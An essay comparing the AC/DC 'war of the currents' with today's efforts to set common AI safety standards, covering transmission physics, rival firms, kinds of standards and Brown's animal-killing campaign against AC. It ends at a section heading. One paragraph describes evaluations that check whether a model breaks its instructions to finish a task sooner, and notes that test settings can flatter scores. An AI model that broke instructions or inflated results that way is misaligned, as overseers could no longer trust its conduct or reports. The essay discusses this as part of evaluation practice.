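# The war of the currents as a precedent for choosing AI safety standards

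## The two electrical systems and the AI developers compared with them

The war of the currents was a commercial contest in the United States over how to supply electricity. Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current (DC), which flows in one direction. George Westinghouse and others sold alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. The contest ran from about 1886, when Westinghouse opened his first commercial system, to 1896, when AC from a power station at Niagara Falls reached Buffalo. By then the company that had absorbed Edison's business was selling AC equipment as well.

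A small number of companies now compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Each has its own methods for testing its models and guarding against their misuse, and nobody yet knows whether those methods will converge or what would make them converge. The war of the currents looks like a precedent because the rival electrical companies ended up selling the same kind of current. How good a precedent it is depends on why they did so, and physics is a large part of the reason.

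### Why voltage set the reach of a power station

Current is the amount of electric charge that passes a point in a wire each second, and engineers measure it in amperes. Voltage, in volts, is the pressure that pushes the charge along. Resistance, in ohms, is the wire's opposition to the flow. The Roots of Progress' *Why AC won the Electricity Wars*, an essay for general readers, compares resistance to friction: energy spent on overcoming it turns to heat and never reaches the customer. Two rules connect these quantities:

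- power sent = voltage × current
- power lost in the wire = current × current × resistance

The current counts twice in the second rule and only once in the first. Most of AC's advantage comes out of that.

A station sending out 11 kilowatts could supply about a hundred lamps of the 1880s. At 110 volts, the voltage Edison chose, its line would carry 100 amperes. If the line had a resistance of 0.1 ohm, it would lose 100 × 100 × 0.1, or 1,000 watts, about 9 per cent of the power sent. At 1,100 volts, the same power would need only 10 amperes, and the loss would be 10 × 10 × 0.1, or 10 watts. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss by a factor of a hundred. It also keeps lamps at the far end from burning dim, because the line uses up only 1 of the 1,100 volts, instead of 10 of the 110.

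A company could instead reduce the loss with thicker wire, which has less resistance, but copper was expensive. Holding the resistance to 0.1 ohm on a circuit that runs a mile out and a mile back takes a conductor a little over an inch thick and roughly 16 tonnes of copper. The historian Andre Millard notes in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* that copper rose from 10 cents a pound in 1886 to 20 cents in 1888, after a French syndicate cornered the market. The copper for this one line, serving a hundred lamps, would have gone from about $3,500 to about $7,000. At 1,100 volts, a company that accepted the same 1,000-watt loss could have used wire with a hundredth of the cross-section and paid $35 to $70. Doubling the length of a line quadruples the copper it needs, because the wire must be twice as long and, to keep the resistance the same, have twice the cross-section.

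This is what confined Edison's stations to about a mile. Estimates of the limit vary. The Roots of Progress gives a radius of half a mile, and Millard says 110 volts did not pay beyond a mile. Carlson (1995), in *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm*, puts the limit at one or two miles. The spread is not surprising, because the limit was economic: a company could afford a longer line if enough customers shared the copper. Edison's first central station in New York, on Pearl Street, lit one square mile according to ETHW's *AC vs. DC*, an article in an online encyclopedia of engineering history, and he reckoned that he would need 36 stations to cover Manhattan below Central Park. (That part of the island is far smaller than 36 square miles, so either he expected to pack the stations closer than distance alone required or the one-square-mile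 figure is generous.)

Edison's engineers found a partial remedy. They connected two 110-volt generators end to end, which gave 220 volts across the outer pair of wires, and ran a third wire from the point between the generators so that each lamp still received 110. According to ETHW, this three-wire system saved 62 per cent of the copper and tripled the area a station could serve, to three square miles. Millard puts its outer limit at about six miles, which is hard to reconcile with ETHW's figure. Even if the system reached six miles, a thinly settled district would have been a poor market, because it needed long runs of copper between paying houses.

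But 1,100 volts was unsuitable for use inside a house, because it would destroy a lamp made for 110 volts and could kill the householder. A supplier needed high voltage on the line and low voltage in the house, and the transformer provided both. A transformer is two coils of wire around a shared iron core. AC in the first coil magnetises the iron first one way and then the other, and this changing magnetism drives a current in the second coil, although no wire joins the two. The ratio of turns sets the ratio of voltages. With 1,000 turns on the first coil and 100 on the second, 1,100 volts go in and 110 come out, while the current rises from 10 amperes to nearly 100. Steady DC produces steady magnetism, which drives no current in the second coil. Engineers in the 1880s had no comparably cheap way to change the voltage of DC.

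With transformers, a power station no longer had to be in the middle of its customers. In the first American demonstration, at Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in March 1886, the engineer William Stanley sent current along 4,000 feet of line at 500 volts and stepped it down to 100 volts for the lamps in main street businesses. This opened up a market in small towns. Carlson lists New Rochelle, Kansas City, Syracuse and Putnam, Connecticut, among the first places to buy AC systems from the Thomson-Houston company, and explains that they had too few people per mile for a DC system to recover the cost of its copper.

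### What direct current did better

A sensible buyer in 1887 could still choose DC, especially to run motors. Before about 1890 nobody made an AC motor useful enough to sell widely, while DC motors already drove elevators and workshop machines. A station that sold only light earned nothing during the day. According to ETHW, Edison's system did not make a profit until motors designed by Frank Sprague, an engineer who later pioneered electric railways, created daytime demand for its power. DC also worked with batteries, which take in and give out current in one direction. An operator could charge batteries when demand was low and use them when a generator stopped.

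DC also had a working meter. Edison's meter recorded how much electricity each customer used, and it worked only on DC. DC generators were also easy to run together. An operator could start a second machine as evening came on, connect it to the same wires and shut it down at midnight. Two AC generators sharing wires must also reverse their current at the same instant, and early AC stations generally gave each machine its own circuit. When a machine failed, everything on its circuit went dark.

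*A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*, a pamphlet the company issued in early 1888, made this case at length. It compared energy losses for a station lighting businesses from four in the afternoon until seven in the morning. It put Edison's losses at 14.7 per cent, with 10 in the generator and 4.7 in the wires, and Westinghouse's at 35.3 per cent, with 30 in the generator, 0.5 in the wires and 4.8 in the transformers. These figures come from a competitor of Westinghouse, and nearly the whole gap depends on the assumption that a Westinghouse generator wasted 30 per cent of the power fed into it. Without the generators, the losses are almost equal, at 4.7 per cent for Edison and 5.3 for Westinghouse. A better AC generator would therefore have removed most of Edison's claimed advantage.

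Buyers had little way to check such figures. The Edison Electric Light Company described how a rival might cheat by running the efficiency test with lamps that gave a lot of light for little power but burned out early, then supplying less efficient lamps that lasted longer to meet the separate promise about lifetime. To catch this, a buyer would have to measure the power going in and the light coming out at the same moment, using the lamps covered by the lifetime guarantee. The company concluded that people should trust the most reputable supplier, by which it meant itself. That conclusion served its interests, but the difficulty was real, and it also arises with AI.

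DC's lead in metering ended quickly, when the Westinghouse engineer Oliver Shallenberger developed an AC meter in April 1888. A practical AC motor took longer. In May 1888 Nikola Tesla, who had once worked for Edison, described one to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers. His motor was polyphase, meaning that it ran on alternating currents that peaked at slightly different times, in this case two, so that their combined magnetic field rotated and turned the motor. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, compares the phases to the cylinders of a car engine, which push in turn and so drive the shaft more evenly than a single cylinder could. The Italian physicist Galileo Ferraris had published the same principle a few weeks before Tesla's lecture. Westinghouse licensed Tesla's patents in July 1888, but his engineers at first failed to make a saleable motor, and in 1890, short of money,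 he suspended the work.

Popular accounts often confuse this sequence of events. ETHW describes the system Westinghouse introduced in 1886 as relying on Tesla's patents, which cannot be right, because Westinghouse did not have them until 1888. The early AC systems were built for lighting and had no good motor, so they competed with Edison on reach and price.

### The companies

Edison designed a whole DC system, from generator to lamp, and opened the Pearl Street station in September 1882. His Edison Electric Light Company held the patents. It gave local companies the exclusive right to use the system in their territory in exchange for a share of their stock, so its income depended on how well those companies did.

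Westinghouse was known for his railway air brake before he entered the electricity business. In 1885 he bought the American rights to a transformer by the Frenchman Lucien Gaulard and his English backer John Gibbs, and paid for Stanley's work on improving it. His first commercial AC system opened in Buffalo in November 1886.

Popular accounts give Thomson-Houston too little attention. A group of shoe manufacturers in Lynn, Massachusetts, founded the company in 1882 to commercialize the inventions of Elihu Thomson and Edwin Houston. It began with arc lamps, whose intense light suited streets and factories. Under Charles Coffin, one of the shoe manufacturers, it concentrated on selling equipment to local power companies. Many of these had little cash, so Coffin accepted their bonds as part of the payment. The firm sold equipment for both AC and DC, and shipped its first AC machine in May 1887.

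The usual count for the end of 1887 is 121 Edison stations, 68 Westinghouse stations and 22 Thomson-Houston stations. The figures show how fast AC had spread in little more than a year, but they are not quite comparable. Millard traces the Edison figure to an estimate for October. The Thomson-Houston figure matches Carlson's tally of the AC systems installed after that first machine, and leaves out the firm's older business in arc lights, which 171 companies were using in 1887. By early 1891, Thomson-Houston had 669 central stations, Westinghouse 323 and Edison 202, on a count that seems to include every kind of lighting.

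### Timeline, 1882 to 1897

Most of the technical dates below follow Carlson, Wise and Edison Tech Center's *AC Power History and Timeline*.

- **September 1882:** Edison opens the Pearl Street station in New York.
- **1885:** Westinghouse buys the American rights to the Gaulard–Gibbs transformer.
- **March 1886:** Stanley demonstrates AC lighting at Great Barrington.
- **November 1886:** Westinghouse opens a commercial AC system in Buffalo.
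- **May 1887:** Thomson-Houston ships its first AC machine.
- **February 1888:** The Edison company circulates its *Warning* about rival systems.
- **May 1888:** Tesla presents his polyphase motor.
- **June 1888:** Harold Brown, a New York electrical engineer, begins a public campaign against AC.
- **July 1888:** Westinghouse licenses Tesla's patents.
- **January 1889:** Edison's companies combine as Edison General Electric.
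- **October 1889:** John Feeks, a lineman, dies among the overhead wires of Manhattan.
- **August 1890:** New York State carries out the first execution by electric chair, using AC.
- **1891:** German and Swiss engineers send polyphase AC about 110 miles, from Lauffen to Frankfurt.
- **April 1892:** Edison General Electric and Thomson-Houston merge as General Electric.
- **May 1892:** Westinghouse wins the contract to light the Chicago world's fair.
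- **May 1893:** The company developing Niagara Falls announces that it will use polyphase AC.
- **June 1895:** Niagara power reaches its first customer, an aluminium works less than a mile away.
- **1896:** Niagara power reaches Buffalo, and General Electric and Westinghouse agree to share patents.
- **1897:** Insurers, engineers and others issue a national code for electrical wiring.

### The AI developers

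A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories hold stronger ones that they have not released. Meta competes with them. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these trail by some months. Like the electrical industry of 1887, the field has a few firms selling rival products for much the same uses. Common safety practice would require them only to test and protect their models in comparable ways, not to build the same kind of model.

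An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test a capability, an evaluator might give the model a practice computer network and record how far it breaks in. To test behaviour, the evaluator might set it an office task that it can finish sooner by breaking its instructions, and see whether it does. In both cases the score depends on which tools the model has, how long it may work, how many attempts count and who grades them. A developer that allows ten attempts will report a higher success rate than one that allows a single attempt, even if their models are identical. The lamp guarantees of 1888 had the same problem, and an outsider who sees only the two published scores cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

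A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Such a document typically names a capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, describes the level at which it becomes a serious concern, and commits the company to particular protections once evaluations suggest that a model has reached that level. The company writes the policy, can rewrite it, and usually judges for itself whether a model has reached the level described. An outside assessor is an organisation independent of the developer that examines its models or practices. The research organisations METR and Apollo Research do this work, as does the British government's AI Security Institute.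 An assessor with only the public version of a model can test what customers see, but it needs access inside the company to check how the developer ran its own evaluations or whether the promised safeguards exist.

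## What a standard is, and the argument from electricity to AI safety

People use the word "standard" for alternating current, for a common test of AI models, and for a rule against releasing dangerous models. Companies have quite different reasons to agree on each, so a lesson from the electrical case may not carry over to the other two.

### Compatibility, measurement and safety

David (2009), in *Technical Standards and Behavioral Norms*, sorts technical standards by what they do for a market. Under slightly plainer names, his three kinds are:

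- A compatibility standard is a shared specification that lets products or systems work together. It allows a company that makes only one component to sell it to the users of many systems.
- A measurement standard is a shared way of testing or reporting that makes results comparable. David calls it a reference standard, and one of its uses is to define a good precisely enough for a quoted price to mean something.
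- A safety standard is a minimum level of protection, or a procedure, that a product or its maker must meet. David groups these with environmental standards, because both limit harms that a sale can impose on other people.

Adopting a common measure can hurt some people, and David describes riots over one in eighteenth-century France. Merchants there quoted wheat at so much silver a bushel, and the bushel was larger in remote villages than in Paris. By David's account, this meant that high prices in Paris drew less grain from distant villages. After the state imposed a standard bushel, a poor harvest and a high price in Paris drew grain out of villages that needed it, and the villagers rioted. A common AI test would also leave some people worse off, including any developer whose own choice of settings had made its model look better than it was.

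### Products, laws and company policies

Edison's system was the leading product in 1887, but a station owner who bought the whole system from one company didn't need manufacturers to agree on anything. A product becomes a de facto standard when other companies start designing their own goods to fit it. *Circular No. A-119* (1998), the US Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on the use of standards, lists de facto standards and company standards separately from voluntary consensus standards, which companies and other interested parties negotiate.

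Laws differ from standards in being compulsory, at least in the World Trade Organization's definitions. Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), a handbook on trade rules, reproduces them: compliance with a standard is voluntary, and compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory. A standard can cross that line, because it becomes mandatory once a regulation refers to it. (Usage varies. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a definition that allows a standard to be either.)

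The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are company policies, even where they are similar, because each binds only the company that wrote it. They would amount to a common standard if an outsider could hold all three companies to the same text. Trade officials call checking against a standard conformity assessment, which includes testing, inspection and certification. Without a shared text, an outside assessor can still examine a developer, but only against the developer's own promises or the assessor's own opinion of what is safe.

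### The definitions applied to six cases

The last column of this table assumes that no law, insurer or buyer forces the company to comply.

| Case | Kind of standard | What a company loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| AC or DC | Compatibility | Customers who own motors or meters for the other current |
| 25 or 60 cycles | Compatibility | Direct connection to stations on the other frequency |
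| A rule on wire insulation | Safety | Little at first, and it saves money on wire |
| Shared software for evaluations | Compatibility, and measurement if it fixes the test settings | The use of tests that others have written |
| A reporting template | Compatibility and measurement | Readers who want to compare its reports with others |
| A promise to withhold a dangerous model | A company policy, or a safety standard if developers adopt the same rule | Little at first, and it can release the model sooner |

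Even the choice between AC and DC raised a compatibility problem for only some customers. A lamp filament glows whichever way the current flows, so a lamp of the right voltage worked on either system, and customers who only wanted light had little reason to care which one they got. Customers with DC motors cared a good deal. A legal limit on voltage would have been worded as a safety standard, but it would also have gone far towards deciding the compatibility question, because AC needed high voltage to carry power over long distances.

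The choice between 25 and 60 cycles a second divided companies that had already chosen AC. Stations on different frequencies cannot connect directly, because their currents do not reverse in step. Niagara's engineers picked 25 cycles as a compromise. Lamps flickered at anything lower, and the machines that turned AC into DC for motors and street railways ran well at that frequency. *An Unusual Frequency* (Blalock, 2015) reports that 60 cycles was not yet the definitive American standard in the 1890s, and that Niagara's success made 25 a standard for large, slow-turning machines. *The technical story of the frequencies* (Lamme, 1918), a history by the Westinghouse engineer Benjamin Lamme, explains why these two frequencies had outlasted the others, and Lamme still saw an apparent need for both. The industry had settled on AC but still had two incompatible versions of it twenty years later.

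Agreeing on a frequency was also easier than keeping to it, because the compatibility standard needed a measurement standard underneath it. According to an article in IEEE Spectrum, Henry Warren, a Boston inventor, built a clock whose motor kept step with the electricity supply, and found that it lost 10 to 15 minutes a day. He telephoned the power station to say that its frequency was about half a cycle off. This fits the clock's error, since half a cycle in 60 comes to 12 minutes a day. The staff answered that their instruments were correct. In October 1916 Warren installed a master clock at the station, which let the operator compare the supply with a pendulum. As more stations bought such clocks, they could hold the same frequency closely enough to share power.

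Safety standards have the same dependence. A rule against bad insulation is a safety standard because bad insulation in one house may start a fire that burns down that house and the one next door, even though it does not stop the neighbour's lamps from working. To enforce the rule, an inspector needs a way to tell good insulation from bad. Lamme's collected *Electrical Engineering Papers* describes an example from the testing of generators and motors. In the early days, engineers considered a machine fairly good if its temperature rose by 60 to 75 degrees Celsius on continuous test. In about 1892, Westinghouse's testing room began working to a limit of 40 degrees. Lamme never learned who had chosen the number: "It just came and stayed." Testers who had seen machines rise by 60 or 70 degrees now worried that a machine might burn up after a rise of 42.

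The temperature limit was only as reliable as the thermometer reading. One tester announced that he could halve the temperature of a railway motor, but he had left off the cotton waste that testers packed around the thermometer bulb. Others put the thermometer on the coldest part of the winding and were puzzled when a machine with a low reading burned out. An AI safety framework that names a dangerous level of capability without specifying how to test for it has the same weakness.

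Shared evaluation software can belong to two classes of standard. It is a compatibility standard if a test written once will run on any developer's model. To be a measurement standard as well, it must fix the settings that affect scores, such as the number of attempts.

A reporting template can be a measurement standard for some of its entries and barely one for others. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable label to accompany an AI system, with entries on bias, energy use and the origins of its data. The common file format is a compatibility standard, because a regulator's software in one country could read a label from another. The energy entry is also a measurement standard, because the proposal would fix the task, the hardware and the method. For bias, a developer would have to report at least one overall measure and one that compares groups, but could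 choose which ones if it documented the choice. Wasi and colleagues allow this choice because no single definition of fairness is correct everywhere. As a result, two labels could both follow the rules and still not show which system treats people more fairly.

A promise to withhold a dangerous model starts as one company's policy. It would become a safety standard if several developers adopted the same rule, with the same threshold and test. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119*, in the revision that replaced the 1998 text, counts test methods, formats for exchanging information and management practices as standards, but excludes codes of ethics and standards of personal conduct. Under that definition, a written procedure for deciding whether to release a model would probably qualify, but a pledge to behave responsibly would not.

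OMB also advises agencies that standards for terms, units and test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. AI developers could use that difference, since they might agree on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons long before they agree on what score should stop a release.

### Four routes to a common standard

Companies can arrive at a shared standard through market adoption, agreement in a committee, a large buyer's specification or law.

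In market adoption, buyers choose among rival specifications until one prevails. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, separates cases in which an owner, or sponsor, promotes its specification from those in which nobody owns it, such as the QWERTY keyboard. He classes AC against DC as a contest between sponsors. A sponsor may deliberately keep its system incompatible, because customers who would find it expensive to switch are worth more later. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, call such contests standards wars and include electricity transmission among their examples. Optimists think these wars produce a standard quickly, because rivals race for early customers. But buyers who fear backing the loser may put off buying, and the better system does not always win.

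In a committee, interested parties negotiate the text of a standard. OMB counts the result as a voluntary consensus standard only if the process is open, no single interest dominates it, and objectors have a fair hearing and a right of appeal. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. According to Farrell and Simcoe, committees reach agreement more often than standards wars do, but more slowly, particularly where members can block a proposal.

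Most standards committees cannot enforce what they write. They depend on persuasion and on network effects, the benefits each user of a system gains as others join it. Farrell and Simcoe report that compatibility standards make up about 43 per cent of American National Standards, and that much of the rest concerns measurement and safety. Committees therefore write many safety standards, but it is less clear why a company would follow one voluntarily, since a safety rule seldom becomes more useful to a company when its rivals follow it too.

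A large buyer can help establish a standard without negotiating it. Wal-Mart helped to standardise radio tags for tracking goods by committing to one specification, and film studios helped to end the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD. The main advantage of this approach is speed, but the quality of the standard depends heavily on who chooses it.

Law can also be quick, and it applies even to companies that would turn down a buyer. The US Federal Communications Commission coordinated the country's move from analogue to digital television. But officials may lack expertise or come under the influence of the industry they regulate, and their choice may be hard to undo when the technology changes.

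Farrell and Simcoe classify the paths to compatibility a little differently, grouping buyers, governments and dominant companies together as parties strong enough to impose a standard. Their remaining path is the converter, a device or procedure that lets incompatible systems work together, so that nobody has to choose between them. For AI safety it seems better to treat buyers and governments separately, because a developer can refuse a buyer's contract and still sell to everyone else.

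In practice the routes overlap. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It became a de facto requirement in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules, without a treaty. Federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in their purchasing and regulation unless that would be unlawful or impractical, so a committee's standard can become a requirement for companies through a contract or a rule. Mergers leave fewer companies to compete or to disagree in committee, but they are not a separate route.

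### The argument in numbered premises

The case for treating the war of the currents as a precedent runs as follows:

1. Public contest, merger and a large buyer settled AC against DC.
2. AI safety practices resemble electrical systems in the respects that made those forces decisive.
3. The same forces act on AI developers.

So those forces could settle AI safety practices too.

4. In the electrical case, they picked the better and safer option.

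So people can trust them to do it again.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes. If AC would have won anyway because it was cheaper to transmit, then the contest, the merger and the buyer may have affected only when it won and who profited. According to Greenstein's summary of a 1988 study by David and Julie Ann Bunn, AC was probably the better system for widespread use, but Edison's and Westinghouse's decisions and the converters between the two currents helped determine how the industry chose it. This supports premise 1 as an account of how AC won, but it does not establish that DC could have won instead, which we would need to know to credit the contest with the result.

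The differences between kinds of standard matter most for premise 2. The choice between AC and DC was mainly about compatibility, and the AI practices most like it are shared testing software and reporting formats. A rule against releasing dangerous models is closer to the insulation rule, which a company can break without making its products incompatible with everyone else's. Wasi and colleagues raise a further difficulty with their own precedent, a certification for how companies manage information security. An AI model may respond to a new kind of prompt in ways that nobody tested when it was certified. Electrical equipment could also fail after passing a test, but engineers had a much better idea of the conditions it would face.

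Premise 3 could be true and still do little to support the argument. Developers could criticise each other's safety records, merge, and compete for a government contract without changing their safety practices. A contract that specifies only price and capability will lead them to agree on those, but not necessarily on safety.

Premise 4 contains two claims, because a system can carry power more cheaply over distance without being safer. Economists also disagree about whether markets generally find the best technology. David has argued that typists settled on an inferior keyboard in QWERTY, and Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute his evidence. Farrell and Simcoe observe that a real test would need something like an early lead assigned at random, which rarely happens.

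The last step also assumes that buyers can tell good from bad. A customer in 1890 could see whether the lamps were lit and how much the bill was. Someone choosing an AI service has no comparable way to tell whether the developer's safeguards work, and may find out that they don't only when they fail. Even if these forces could settle AI safety practices, they might not settle them well, in which case the precedent would be a warning.

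### Earlier comparisons between electricity and AI

Earlier writers have used the history of electricity to think about AI without relying on this whole argument. In April 2022, two authors drafted lessons from electricity regulation in the United States and Britain. They cautioned that neither had a background in history, that they had spent about two weeks on the work, and that one of them thought it more likely than not to contain an important error. They later posted it as a draft because they would not have posted it otherwise.

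Their main inference is that serious accidents create an opening for regulation, and that companies with something to gain will also try to use that opening. They add that technical experts have the most influence early on, that insurers can raise safety standards, and that public intervention doesn't have to hold an industry back. Their example of the last point is Britain. It trailed American practice until a board created by the state built a national grid, and it caught up within nine years.

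None of this requires premise 1, since the rules they describe came largely from accidents, insurers and engineers. They need a looser form of premise 2, that AI resembles electricity in having many uses, only some of them dangerous. They also need something like premise 3, that accidents and commercial interests will put pressure on AI regulation as both did on electrical rules. Their evidence counts against premise 4. In their account, Edison used fatal accidents to argue against AC, but he failed to stop it and spread confusion about the real hazards.

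In a Fortune column, *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity*, Jones (2024) compares AI with electricity more broadly. She grants that people in the 1880s were right to fear exposed wires, and credits education, business safety measures and regulation with making electricity something people could live with. At the Harvard conference she was covering, a show of hands suggested that most of the business leaders present thought it was too early to regulate AI. The law professor Noah Feldman pointed out that electricity is "probably the most regulated industry in U.S. history" and still innovates. Jones concludes that if AI follows the same course, it will be highly regulated and keep growing, but she doesn't say how it would get there.

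Her comparison relies on part of premise 2, that both technologies are useful and dangerous. She half-jokingly suggests that OpenAI's Sam Altman might be today's Edison and Anthropic's Dario Amodei today's Tesla, but her conclusion doesn't depend on how AC beat DC. Feldman's example counters the claim that regulation must stop an industry from growing. It is weaker evidence about safety, because much electricity regulation concerns prices and local monopolies.

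## Safety warnings used against a competitor

According to premise 1, a public contest helped decide between AC and DC. Between 1888 and 1890, much of that contest was about which current was more likely to kill people. Edison's company and its allies were losing customers to AC when they warned that it was deadly and asked governments to restrict it.

A safety warning is a competitive attack when its makers or funders sell a rival product and aim the warning, or the rule they ask for, at the competitor's product instead of at the hazard wherever it occurs. Such a warning can still be accurate. Some of what Edison's side said about AC was true, so proof that his company helped pay for the campaign does not settle whether people should have listened.

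### The pamphlet and the 300-volt rule

Most of the argument in the Edison Electric Light Company's *Warning* of February 1888 concerns patents and money, although historians often treat it as the start of the safety campaign. The company told buyers that its patents covered every practical incandescent lamp, that a rival's promise to protect them from lawsuits was worthless, and that they would have to pay the damages. Safety came third in its list of eight things a good system needed. The company gave the danger of AC one paragraph in the main argument, reasoning that if interrupting a current makes it more destructive, reversing it must be worse still. It also reprinted reports of deaths from high-voltage AC.

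A run of deaths in New York that spring made the subject more urgent. A boy named Streiffer died after touching a stray telegraph wire on East Broadway, and two men, Witte and Murray, died within the following month. Harold Brown, a self-employed engineer who had once installed arc lights for the Brush Electric Company, wrote about the deaths to the city's Evening Post on 5 June 1888. (The archive that holds the *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post* catalogues it under 1889 by mistake.)

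Brown connected AC with none of the three deaths, though later accounts often say it caused all of them. He distinguished AC from steady current and from "pulsating" current, which flows one way but in surges. He blamed pulsating current for nearly all the deaths from arc lighting, including those of Streiffer and Witte. Yet he did not want to ban it, because he thought sound insulation and automatic cut-offs would make it "fairly safe". He did want to ban AC, which he called "damnable".

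Brown ended with six rules. Five dealt with arc lighting and followed from his account of how people had died. They limited the number of lamps on a circuit, set a minimum for insulation, and required devices that would protect people when a wire broke or made contact with the earth. The sixth prohibited the use of AC above 300 volts.

Limiting AC to 300 volts would have removed most of its commercial advantage. Westinghouse's street mains ran at about 1,000 volts. At 300 volts, the same line would have needed about 11 times as much copper to keep losses the same. AC's copper saving over Edison's three-wire system would have fallen from roughly thirtyfold to less than threefold, and AC companies would still have had to buy transformers.

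Brown made the cost sound much smaller. In a December 1888 circular, catalogued as *Publication, Harold P Brown, December 1888*, he told public figures that companies would only need to add about twice as much wire as they already had, for three times as much in all. His figure is about right if a company thickens its wire in proportion to the current. But the line would then waste more than three times as much power, and lamps at the far end would be dimmer.

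Opponents also pointed to Brown's own inventions. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) reports that Brown held patents for running incandescent and arc lamps on the same high-voltage circuit. Brown answered that he had withdrawn his device from sale in 1883 and had never meant such voltages to enter homes.

### The animal tests

Critics told New York's Board of Electrical Control that Brown had no scientific evidence that AC was the more dangerous current. Brown asked Edison if he could use some instruments, and Edison gave him space in his laboratory and the help of his assistant Arthur Kennelly, a trained electrical engineer. The main tests took place in 1888.

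| Date | Animal | Direct current | Alternating current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | First dog | 800 volts for 2 seconds: died after some minutes | Not tried |
| 9 July | Second dog | 290 volts for 1 second: survived | 290 volts for 2 seconds: survived, weakened; 800 volts for 3 seconds: died within half a minute |
| 30 July | One dog | Up to 1,000 volts: survived | 330 volts: died |
| 3 August | Three dogs | Not tried | 300 volts: all died |
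| 5 December | Two calves | Not tried | 770 volts for 8 seconds (first calf) and an unrecorded voltage for 5 seconds (second): both died |
| 5 December | One horse | Not tried | Unrecorded voltage for 5 and 15 seconds: survived; a higher one for 25 seconds: died |

On 30 July, Brown held a public demonstration on a dog at Columbia College. *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest to Show the Dangers of Alternating Current* (Kean, 2021) describes the dog as a 76-pound Newfoundland mix. Brown shocked it several times with DC at increasing voltages, then killed it with AC. Some of the audience shouted for him to stop.

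The dog had already received a series of shocks, so nobody could tell how much the earlier ones contributed to its death. P. H. Van der Weyde attacked the experiment in a paper to the National Electric Light Association, a trade body. Its members then resolved unanimously that neither current was dangerous, a claim much less defensible than anything in Brown's letter. In his reply, *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Electrical Review*, Kennelly conceded that Van der Weyde's point about what one could deduce from that dog was "undeniable", but defended Brown's work on other grounds.

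Brown's second demonstration answered this objection in part. The three dogs he killed on 3 August had not received DC first, so weakness from earlier shocks could not explain their deaths. But he did not test DC on a comparable group of dogs, so the demonstration showed that 300 volts of AC could kill a dog but not what 300 volts of DC would have done.

The laboratory had already compared the two currents more directly, with a result less favorable to DC. In Kennelly's *Technical Note* of 9 July 1888, the first dog died after two seconds at 800 volts, applied "direct". He seems to have meant steady DC, since he wrote that he "alternated" the current only for the second dog. Three weeks later, Brown showed an audience at Columbia a dog that survived 1,000 volts of DC. One dog at each voltage proves little, but the audience would have been slower to conclude that DC was safe if they had known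 of the earlier death.

Brown was delighted with the August test. In a letter to Kennelly of 4 August 1888, he predicted that the test would lead to a state law limiting AC to 300 volts by the autumn. He also asked Kennelly to arrange the return of the equipment with Frank Hastings, treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, and to send Hastings the bill for a voltmeter they were giving to the college. Brown added that since no one from the AC companies had come, it was just as well that no Edison man had been there.

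Critics next objected that a dog weighs less than a man, and Hastings helped arrange a test on larger animals in response. On 26 November 1888 he wrote to Kennelly to ask whether the laboratory could kill a horse, and called the matter very important because the state needed to know what voltage to use for executions. According to popular accounts, the test on 5 December killed four calves and a horse, all at 750 volts. Kennelly and Brown's *Technical Note* of 6 December 1888 lists only two calves, and gives 770 volts for the first.

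Brown's team clipped the hair on the first calf's forehead and fastened a wet sponge electrode there and another behind the shoulders. They first used a transformer, but its output dropped from 1,100 volts to 100 when they connected the animal. The calf fell, then stood up nine minutes later. They reconnected it to the generator without the transformer, and it died at once. For the horse, they wrapped wet cotton around the two forelegs. Doctors in the room warned that the current would pass through the chest muscles and miss the heart and spine. The horse survived a momentary shock, then shocks of 5 and 15 seconds, before a stronger current killed it in 25 seconds.

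Westinghouse's reply, which he paid to print as an advertisement, centred on where the electrodes were placed. In his *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post* of 10 December, he compared the test to shooting. An ounce of lead can strike most parts of the body without killing, but a marksman who aims at a vital organ will kill every time. Brown had used large, wet contacts at the brain and spine, whereas accidental shocks usually entered through the hand, where dry skin had more resistance.

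The result for the horse supports him. At 770 volts, about 0.24 amperes would have flowed through the first calf, which had a measured resistance of 3,200 ohms, but only 0.07 amperes through the horse, which measured 11,000 ohms. These figures are rough because resistance changes during a shock. The horse was the hardest of the three animals to kill, and its situation was the closest to that of a lineman touching a wire with each hand.

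Westinghouse then overstated his case too. He claimed that people in ordinary health could withstand more than 1,000 volts of AC without lasting harm, and that AC was less dangerous than DC because its reversals prevented chemical damage to tissue. Brown replied in his *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Times* of 18 December 1888 by proposing a duel in which Westinghouse would take AC through his body while Brown took DC. Westinghouse did not accept. The duel would not have resolved the questions about wet sponges and the path of the current, which Brown had no good answer to.

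Brown was nevertheless right that AC was more dangerous than DC. The French physiologist Arsène d'Arsonval, who had no part in the American quarrel, reported in 1889 that AC killed animals above about 120 volts, while a 420-volt battery killed only when he repeatedly interrupted its current. According to modern safety guidance, AC at power-line frequencies disturbs the heart at a fraction of the direct current needed to do so. Brown's tests were poor evidence for his broadly correct claim, and worse evidence for a 300-volt limit, because he had killed dogs at about 300 volts and had not shown that people would be safe at that voltage.

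### The electric chair and the stolen letters

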